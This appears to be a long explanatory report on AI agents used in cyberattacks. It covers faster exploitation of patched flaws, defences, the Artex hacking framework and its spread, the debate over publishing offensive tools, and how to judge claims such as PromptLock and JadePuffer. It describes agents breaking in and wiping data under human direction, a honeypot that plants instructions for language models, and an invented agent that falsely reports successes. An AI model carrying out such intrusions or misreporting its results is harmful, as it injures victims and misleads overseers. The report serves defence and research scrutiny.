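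The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Established defences therefore still work against many of these attacks, but organisations have less time to put them in place.

A patch protects those who install it but also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. An organisation that takes 14 days to patch is safe if attackers need 30 days to turn that clue into a working attack, but exposed for 12 days if an agent can do it in two. Otto reports that after two flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, but a single working exploit is enough for an attack.

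Patching quickly cannot stop attacks on zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase fits with attackers using AI to find flaws, but the count does not show how they found them, and August is only one month of data.

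Defenders also have more patches to install. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Few organisations can install and check that many changes immediately, so most have to choose which systems to patch first.

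### What security teams can do now

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises it, the advice is to reduce what is exposed to the internet and to patch within hours. That suits the threat from exploit_agent, which could attack as soon as a patch came out. Other findings point to further priorities:

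| What happened | What it suggests doing | What this leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' models entered real systems with exposed login details | Find and replace exposed and default passwords | Break-ins through unknown flaws, as at Hugging Face |
| exploit_agent attacked flaws that patches had revealed | Patch internet-facing systems first and disconnect those nobody needs | Zero-days |
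| exploit_agent left noisy traces | Collect activity logs, and have someone ready to act on alerts at any hour | Attacks that finish before the response |
| A defending agent removed malware but left login details unchanged, and the attacker took 11 of 13 computers | Change login details as part of every clean-up | Attackers who return through another weakness |
| Changes to emulated networks disrupted scripted attacks | Limit which computers can connect to each other, and test the changes first | Attackers who look for another route |

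Slow responses may be the hardest of these problems to fix. Frydman and colleagues cite IBM figures that put the average time to contain a breach at several weeks. The ShinyHunters affiliate described earlier took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a company that left the first alert until the next morning would have been too late.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, published remediation advice for this kind of attack on 30 October. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) addresses organisations facing "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use Artex and similar frameworks. At that speed, some responses have to be automatic, and temporarily suspending an account is a sensible one because staff can easily reverse it if the alert was false.

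Automation is riskier for defenders than for attackers, which helps explain why Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker may lose little if an agent crashes a victim's server, but a company may have to stop work if its own agent crashes one. The defending agent that locked itself out shows that automated defence can go wrong even in a test.

Honeypots can help defenders notice agents sooner. These decoy systems have no legitimate users, so any attempt to log in to one is suspicious. Palisade Research put one on the public internet for its *LLM Agent Honeypot* study, first published in 2024. The honeypot contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore, and the researchers also measured how quickly each visitor responded. In about three months they recorded more than eight million attack attempts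 and identified eight possible AI agents. The study shows that an agent's behaviour can reveal it, but it predates this year's rise in agent attacks, so its count is a poor guide to how common such agents are now.

Decoys might also work inside a company's network, though Palisade did not test this. In the Canadian experiment, an agent tried an old password on a new machine. If a defender had planted that password as a decoy, using it would have raised an alarm.

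Organisations can also use agents to look for weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Expert review is not enough to catch such problems. The router misconfiguration in Zero Energy remained even though specialists had helped to build the range and review its design.

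## Whether publishing a demonstration helps attackers

Some of the best-known frameworks for running hacking agents are free. Their makers intended them for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. By autumn 2026, criminals and spies were using them too. It is much less clear whether those attackers would have done as well without them.

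### From a finding to a finished tool

Publishing a demonstration can mean anything from reporting a result to releasing a finished tool. Defenders can use a result, such as the share of test networks an agent broke into, to decide how worried to be, while attackers learn little from it except that the attempt is worth making. A description of how the system works lets other researchers judge whether the result is plausible. It can also save a skilled attacker some false starts, but someone still has to write the software.

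Publishing working code spares an attacker most of the work of building the tool, leaving only the skill needed to install it and adapt it to new targets. It also lets defenders test their own networks and scientists repeat the experiment. Research code often stops working as the software around it changes, which protects potential victims a little. Maintained tools are the easiest for beginners to use, because someone keeps repairing them and explaining how to use them.

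### Who has used the public frameworks

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released Artex, a maintained tool of this kind, in July 2026. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that the operator supplies a target and an objective, one agent divides the work into tasks, and other agents carry them out. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had begun using it by August.

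The developer of Artex withdrew its code on 8 October, a day after the security company CrowdStrike linked the agent to attacks on South Korean banks, according to *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer as saying that malicious use was "entirely counter to my original intent".

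When Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published their advice on Artex and similar frameworks at the end of October, they were responding to real intrusions. Google's November report added sightings of two more public frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI. Microsoft has since investigated an intrusion that used a fourth, CyberStrikeAI, described in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). The evidence is firmer for some cases than for others:

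| Framework | Reported user | Reported targets | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artex | Most likely a 26-year-old in China, according to CrowdStrike | South Korean banks; the FBI says attackers took data on about 67,000 people | The theft is well established, but the suspect also used Claude Code and police were still investigating in October |
| Artex | Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | CrowdStrike recovered the agents' own records |
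| Artex | Not named | Customers of a ConnectWise backup service, which opened the way to over 2,250 other customer accounts | The FBI reports the compromise as fact |
| CAIRN and PentAGI | Not named | A US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia | Google saw the frameworks in use, which does not establish that anyone got in |
| CyberStrikeAI | Not named | An internet provider | Microsoft reconstructed the intrusion, in which the attacker was querying subscriber records within seven minutes |

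The Vapor Panda case is the most relevant to espionage. CrowdStrike describes the operation in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), one Artex controller attacked organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a likely one at a third. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim has been cited as confirming these findings.

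Accounts of the group's success differ widely. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) puts the number of compromised sensitive targets at 140, whereas The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed post-compromise activity at nine targets. The two figures may count different things. Nine is the safer figure for successful intrusions, and still a serious result for a campaign against governments.

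None of these cases shows a beginner succeeding with a public framework. The FBI says Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. That is an assessment of the tool, and the alert doesn't describe what any user could do before using it. Vapor Panda was already an espionage group, and nobody has published evidence of how skilled the suspect in the bank attacks was.

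### After the withdrawal

Intezer, a security company, counted 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Fewer than 10 new panels appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

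These panel counts don't measure the number of attackers, because many of the panels belong to researchers and red teams, and a panel that moves to a new internet address is counted twice. Half stayed online for eight days or less, which could mean that people were trying the tool out or that attackers were changing servers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes an earlier count of over 1,400 panels, at least a tenth of which were used alongside other malicious tools. Using those tools together doesn't prove an attack, because legitimate testers use many of the same ones.

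The withdrawal did not stop Artex from spreading, but it may not have made matters worse, because adoption was already accelerating. The other 831 panels had appeared by 8 October. At August's rate, only a few dozen would have appeared that month, so most of the 831 probably dated from September and early October.

Publicity probably accelerated the spread of Artex further. In its first ten weeks, the original project collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which programmers use to bookmark code. An English translation that appeared on the day the original was withdrawn had nearly 18,500 less than seven weeks later. During those weeks, security companies and the FBI were publicly warning about Artex, which helped potential victims but may also have advertised the tool.

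A company that discovers misuse of its model can close the account, but the developer of Artex could only stop contributing, because other people already had the code. The FBI lists modified copies, archived copies and a paid edition still in use. At least one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The backdoor is a danger to honest testers as well as criminals.

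### An older argument

Security researchers have argued about public attack tools since at least 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. Critics feared it would help intruders. Supporters replied that intruders could already find these weaknesses and that administrators needed to find them first. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, provided ready-made exploits, and both security teams and attackers have used it ever since.

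In 2020 Paul Litvak, then at Intezer, studied which public attack tools turned up in real attackers' software. Attackers had adopted many of them but rarely used those that required deep understanding. For the most complicated tools, this was reassuring, because the people who most needed help could not make them work.

Agents weaken that reassurance. Guan and colleagues, who built the adaptive worm, note that a person can program Metasploit to try many exploits, but that turning it into a reliable autonomous worm would still take substantial engineering. Someone would have to write software to choose between exploits, recover from failures and decide what to do after a break-in. A language model can now make many of those decisions during an attack.

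Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that imitates attackers, is a more encouraging precedent. Criminals used pirated copies for years. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, and Microsoft took them to court, and two years later Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80%. This suggests that controls on distribution can work even after a tool has leaked. But Fortra had kept the source code private and had a legal claim against the pirates, whereas Artex's developer had given the code away.

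### Openness and restraint

Supporters of openness argue that defenders need to test themselves against what attackers will use. A company can learn which of its alarms an agent sets off by running the agent on its own network, but not from a published success rate. Openness also makes claims easier to check. Many of the doubts about Anthropic's 2025 report arose because outsiders had so little to examine. However, they mostly wanted traces of the intrusions, which Anthropic could have published without giving anyone a tool.

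Public code also lets defenders study the tool. ReversingLabs, another security company, analysed 184 versions of Artex that operators had set up. Two other teams found that the systems Artex attacks can attack it in return, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). These benefits are real, but defenders would have needed them less if attackers had not started using Artex.

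The argument for restraint is that a published framework gives low-skilled attackers something they lack: a way to connect their tools so that an attack continues when something goes wrong. Exploits and scanners have been free for decades, and anyone can rent a capable model, but connecting them has been hard. Anthropic said that building the framework was the hardest part of the 2025 espionage campaign. In the Incalmo experiments, a specialised framework turned a model that nearly always failed into one that nearly always succeeded.

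How much that matters depends on how hard the work still is. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the criminal behind the six-hour credential theft assembled a framework from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The beginner who breached 14 companies used ordinary coding agents. If such agents keep improving, a specialised framework will save attackers less work, and withholding one will give defenders less extra time.

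That weakens the case for restraint, but it also weakens part of the case for openness, because defenders can use the same coding agents to test their own systems. Releasing code also can't be undone, whereas someone who publishes only the findings can still release the code later. When the benefits of waiting are uncertain, this favours publishing in stages, starting with what defenders can use immediately.

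### The worm researchers' middle course

Guan and colleagues published their results but not the worm. Before releasing the paper, they sought guidance from their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. They also chose not to make the worm cover its tracks, because hiding was not necessary to show that the threat was credible.

The paper leaves out the structure that guides the agent's reasoning and most of the tools it can use. The researchers considered how much other scientists needed a detail to understand the threat when deciding whether to withhold it. They plan to release the test network and an account of how they contained the worm. Their university is working on a process for vetted researchers to request the worm itself.

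Outsiders can still check a good deal. Comparing the paper's figures with each other shows that the paper slightly overstates the share of the network the worm took over. Once the test network is public, outsiders will be able to judge how easy its machines were to break into, try out defences on it, and see how their own agents compare.

Outsiders cannot check the paper's most important explanation. The researchers say that a small model succeeded because the framework gave it the right information at the right time, but they have withheld the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that some tool contained hints suited to these particular machines. Another team could build its own framework around the same model and try it on the public network. Success would be good support for the explanation, but failure might only mean that the new framework was worse.

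Vetted access would largely solve this problem if the university included sceptics and let them publish what they find. Preferably, the people deciding who gets access would not be the researchers' own colleagues. Guan and colleagues want the field to agree on common rules for redaction and access, and recommend that independent reviewers examine how such experiments are contained, separately from the scientific results. They suggest borrowing from biology, where institutions already review research that could be misused.

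Withholding details is a limited safeguard. Capable attackers can still learn from the paper that a model small enough for one graphics processor can run a worm, and that they should direct their effort at the framework. A state agency could probably work out the rest. The redactions mainly hinder people who could run a finished worm but couldn't build one, and those people would gain most from the code.

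### What would show that a publication caused attacks

The number of attacks that use a published tool is not the number it caused. What matters is the difference it made:

additional attacks = attacks that happened − attacks that would have happened without the publication

Cisco Talos judged that releasing Artex as open-source software "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. That is very plausible, but wider adoption does not necessarily mean more victims. If Vapor Panda would have attacked the same ministries with a private framework, its use of Artex added no victims. But if Artex let the group attack 200 organisations in the time it would otherwise have spent on 50, publication contributed to the other 150 attacks, even though it created no new attackers.

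The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September began soon after Artex appeared, but more capable models became available in the same months, so timing alone cannot show whether publishing Artex helped attackers. It would be better to compare attacks that Artex makes easier with similar attacks that it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first kind rose from 100 a month to 180 and the second from 100 to 150. If better models had affected both equally, the publication would account for about 30 of the extra attacks each month. In practice, it would be hard to find two kinds of attack that new models affect equally.

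The English translation might have provided another test. If the tool itself mattered, the translation should have increased attacks by English speakers more than attacks by Chinese speakers. But the translation appeared just as Artex became famous, so the effects of language and publicity are hard to separate.

Attackers' logs could provide more direct evidence. The most convincing evidence that publication helps attackers would be logs of someone repeatedly failing to break into companies with an ordinary coding agent, then succeeding against similar targets with an unmodified public framework. Logs could also provide evidence against this, if they showed attackers abandoning the framework because their usual agent worked just as well.

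Researchers could measure how much a public framework helps beginners without waiting for more victims. They could randomly assign beginners to use a coding agent either alone or with the framework, have both groups attack an isolated network, and compare their completion rates. If the difference were close to zero, the argument for withholding similar frameworks would be much weaker. A large difference would show that publication can lower the skill needed for an attack, though estimating the number of additional attacks would still require knowing how many beginners wanted to carry them out.

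## How to read a demonstration accurately

Few demonstrations come with a randomised trial of beginners, so readers usually have to judge them from a press release, a paper or a news story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier field went wrong by relying on striking results. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs.

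Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticise research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Hacking demonstrations can have the same problems. An engineer who knows where a file is may name the right computer in the instructions, or give the agent exactly the tool it needs.

### Eight questions about a stolen recipe

Suppose a security company announces that its AI agent "stole a bakery's secret recipe in nine minutes". The company, the bakery and all the details are invented. Eight questions show what the agent achieved:

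| Question | The company's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent told? | To copy the biscuit recipe from the office server | It did not have to work out what was valuable or where to look |
| What did people do? | Gave it a login for one computer and restarted it when it stalled | The test began after the break-in, and someone had to notice the stall |
| How did they choose the target? | They built a network of six computers and left a password in an open file | The agent might fail on a network that nobody had prepared |
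| How many runs failed? | Seven of eight | The nine minutes describe the only success |
| What was the comparison? | A trainee without AI found the recipe in twelve minutes | The agent saved three minutes when it worked |
| Who checked success? | An engineer opened the files; the agent had claimed three successes, but two of the files were shopping lists | The agent's own reports would have tripled the success rate |
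| What did it cost? | $4 per run in model fees, and three weeks' work by two engineers | One success cost $32 in fees, plus the engineers' pay |
| Which model was it? | A ten-month-old model with its safeguards switched off | A newer model might do better, but the public version might refuse |

The company could fairly say that, in one of eight runs, an agent that already had a login copied a named file from a small test network. The trainee's result matters most for judging whether AI lowers the minimum skill needed. If a trainee can do the job without AI, the agent's success does not show that the job now takes less skill.

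The company's answers need enough detail for others to check them. Anthropic, for instance, estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign but gave no count of the tasks.

The first question also separates what Summerfield and colleagues call capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do, including when nobody asks. The bakery agent had orders to take the recipe, so its success is evidence of capability only. For misuse, capability usually matters more, because the operator supplies the intent.

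### What one success is worth

If the agent had succeeded in its only run, its observed success rate would be 100%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5%, or one success in forty runs, because the interval excludes true rates that would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time.

More successes narrow it quickly. For *n* successes in *n* runs:

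lower bound = 0.025^(1/*n*)

If an agent succeeds in ten out of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate has a lower bound of 69%. The bakery agent succeeded in one of eight runs, which gives an interval from about 0.3% to 53%, so the company has learned little about how often it would work.

These calculations assume that the company reports every run. If it had tried 40 times and published only the one success, the correct lower bound on the success rate would be about 0.06%, and a reader who assumed there had been only one run would estimate that bound forty times too high.

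Attacks also consist of many steps. If an agent completes each of ten steps 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all ten about 60% of the time:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Three independent attempts at the whole chain bring the chance of at least one success to about 94%:

1 − (1 − 0.60)^3 ≈ 0.94

The same agent can look very reliable if the reported success rate is per step, mediocre if it is for one attempt, and very reliable again if it is for three attempts.

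Steps in a chain often don't fail independently, because one problem can ruin all of them. If the only problem is a connection that drops in 5% of runs, all ten steps succeed in 95% of runs. If each step instead fails in a different 5% of runs, only 50% of runs succeed. The 60% figure, which assumes independence, lies between these limits, and we can't tell from the step success rates alone which limit is closer to the truth.

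Success rates over repeated attempts can be even more misleading. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60% of networks and never on the other 40%, because those have no flaw it can exploit. Its average success rate is 60%, but a second or third attempt adds nothing. Defenders can also learn from a failed attempt. If their improvements cut the agent's chance from 60% to 30% and then 10%, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 75% of the time, instead of the 94% expected if each attempt had an independent 60% chance.

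The same problem makes some tests smaller than they look, as with Luo and colleagues' 300 servers, which shared 30 flaws.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET found an unfamiliar program, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program used a language model to write code that could search a computer, copy files and encrypt them. Ransomware encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment for restoring them.

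ESET (2025) called the program "the first AI-powered ransomware" in the headline of its press release, but described it as a proof of concept in the text. ESET had already said in its first announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted*, that the program was probably not "fully operational malware deployed in the wild", meaning in use against real victims.

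Some news reports blurred this distinction. Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, first said that ESET had found the ransomware in the wild, but later said the opposite. In Tom's Hardware, the subheading of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* credited "hackers" with finding a use for local AI models.

PromptLock came from New York University. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and ESET did not know where it came from. After the researchers contacted ESET, the company updated its post on 3 September but maintained that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is reasonable if "ransomware" describes what a program does rather than who uses it.

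ESET described PromptLock accurately but concluded too much from it. Its researcher Anton Cherepanov said that AI had eliminated "the need for teams of skilled developers". PromptLock could not support that claim, because ESET did not know who had written it. It turned out to be the work of a professor and a team of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

*Ransomware 3.0*, a university paper by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), describes "a closed-loop attack campaign without human involvement". But the researchers assumed that the program was already running on the victim's computer. Their test left out how it would get there, spread to other machines or avoid security software, and any ransom negotiation. They also predicted that people without expertise in writing malware could use such a system to run a whole campaign, but they did not test whether beginners could do this.

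ESET initially believed that hackers had made PromptLock, and Raz took this as a sign that the program was viable, Washington Square News (2025) reported. ESET's mistake is evidence that the code looked plausible to experts, but it does not show that the program could get past a company's defences.

The OECD's AI incident monitor has a useful term for such cases. It classed PromptLock, NYU's ransomware prototype, as a "hazard" because it could plausibly lead to harm but had not caused any (*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, OECD, 2025).

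The correction could also mislead people into concluding that criminals were not using AI for extortion. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* made this point at the time. In the same month as ESET's announcement, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment.

### The 80% figure from MIT Sloan

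Another well-known claim came with a precise number. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks to groups that used AI:

2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

This counts every attack by any group that the researchers classed as using AI. If a group had used a chatbot once to translate a message, all its attacks would count. Even if the groups were classed correctly, the result would not show how many attacks involved AI.

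The total is also questionable, because another table in the paper lists ten "AI Associated" ransomware groups whose 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. Eight of the ten account for the 2,272. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten, not of all ransomware attacks. It also depends heavily on the classification of LockBit, the largest of the eight, without which the share would fall to 52%.

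The evidence for classing these groups as AI users was weak. Techzine reported that critics could not tell how the researchers had determined that AI was involved. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of the US government advisories the paper cites mention AI. The paper even lists WannaCry and NotPetya, both malware from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

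The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary says that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". *Newsletter #59* (2025), from the research group Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, says that 80% of attacks "are now powered by AI". TechRadar then ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. A reader who saw only the later versions would not know that the researchers had counted groups rather than uses of AI.

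Two of the paper's four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's 2025 report, wrote that he monitored many of the groups and that the claim about them was untrue. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025.

Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). That goal is sensible but hard to reconcile with a subtitle that already gave a percentage. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from a related article. The paper is being updated following reviews, according to an editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*.

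### How negative results expire

Beaumont did more than dispute the 80% figure. "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He cited companies that respond to attacks, which had found that intruders mostly got in with stolen passwords or through unpatched devices. That was good evidence against the 80% figure but weaker evidence that AI played no part, because an agent can use a stolen password too.

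About eight months later, the security company Sysdig described an attack it called JadePuffer. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026), an agent broke into an exposed server, collected login details, moved deeper into the network, and encrypted and wiped a company's production database. Beaumont's statement may have been true in 2025, but it was no longer true after July 2026.

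Some accounts of JadePuffer overstated it by leaving out the human operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who stressed that a person had directed the agent and appeared to be unskilled. The operator had not made sure to keep the keys needed to restore the data and had not provided their own payment address. If Walton is right, the agent let an amateur do serious damage but did not make up for the amateur's ignorance of how extortion works.

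Negative results can become outdated suddenly because small improvements at each step compound. An agent that completes each of ten independent steps 80% of the time finishes the whole chain in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. A test that counted only complete attacks might show almost no progress at first, then rapid progress. Researchers can give earlier warning by reporting how far each failed run got.

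A failed run is a poor guide to what a model could do with better support. The same model can succeed with a better framework, as happened with Incalmo, or with better tools, more time or a larger budget.

Few failures also provide little evidence, even about the exact system under test. If an agent fails in all *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

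An agent that fails all five of its attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 52%, and one that fails all ten could have a rate as high as 31%. Researchers would need to see about 370 failures in a row to rule out a 1% success rate, and even that rate could be enough for a criminal who can try thousands of targets.

Sound negative results are still useful if the reader knows their date and conditions. RAND's trial remains evidence about people using 2025 chatbots, even though an agent solved the same challenges within months. A report of a negative result should give the model, the framework and the number of attempts. It also helps to say in advance what would justify a new test, such as a major new model or a framework that does much better on similar tasks.

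Positive results can also go out of date. A provider may tighten its safeguards, or the owners of vulnerable systems may fix the flaw the attack used. The demonstration would still show that the attack once worked, but not that someone could repeat it today.

### Sentences that the evidence supports

A fair description of a demonstration includes what the system did and under what conditions. For a trial, it also includes the difference between the groups and how certain that difference is. For an incident, it includes who established what happened. The word "first" usually needs a definition. ESET used it for PromptLock, Sysdig for JadePuffer and Google for exploit_agent, and each company meant something different.

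The examples below describe PromptLock, RAND's trial and JadePuffer. The account of JadePuffer comes from Sysdig's investigation, so the researcher and the journalist both name the company.

| Evidence | A researcher could write | A journalist could write | A security team could tell its managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: PromptLock | "In laboratory tests, a program that used an open-weight model carried out parts of a ransomware attack on computers where it was already running." | "University researchers built AI-powered ransomware to show that it was possible. ESET found no attacks that used it." | "We know of no attacks with this prototype, but we should check that we could restore our files after one like it." |
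| Trial: RAND | "Among 157 participants, novices with 2025 chatbots completed the easiest attack more often than those without, by an estimated 18 percentage points, but chance could explain the difference." | "A trial found no clear evidence that 2025 chatbots helped beginners complete practice attacks. It did not test AI agents." | "This trial does not show that we are safe from beginners, because they can now use agents." |
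| Incident: JadePuffer | "Sysdig documented an intrusion in which an agent directed by a person encrypted and wiped a production database. One case does not tell us how common such attacks are." | "Someone used an AI agent to break into a company and destroy data, according to Sysdig. An outside analyst thinks the attacker was an amateur." | "An agent got in through an exposed server. We should patch ours and keep backups where an intruder cannot reach them." |
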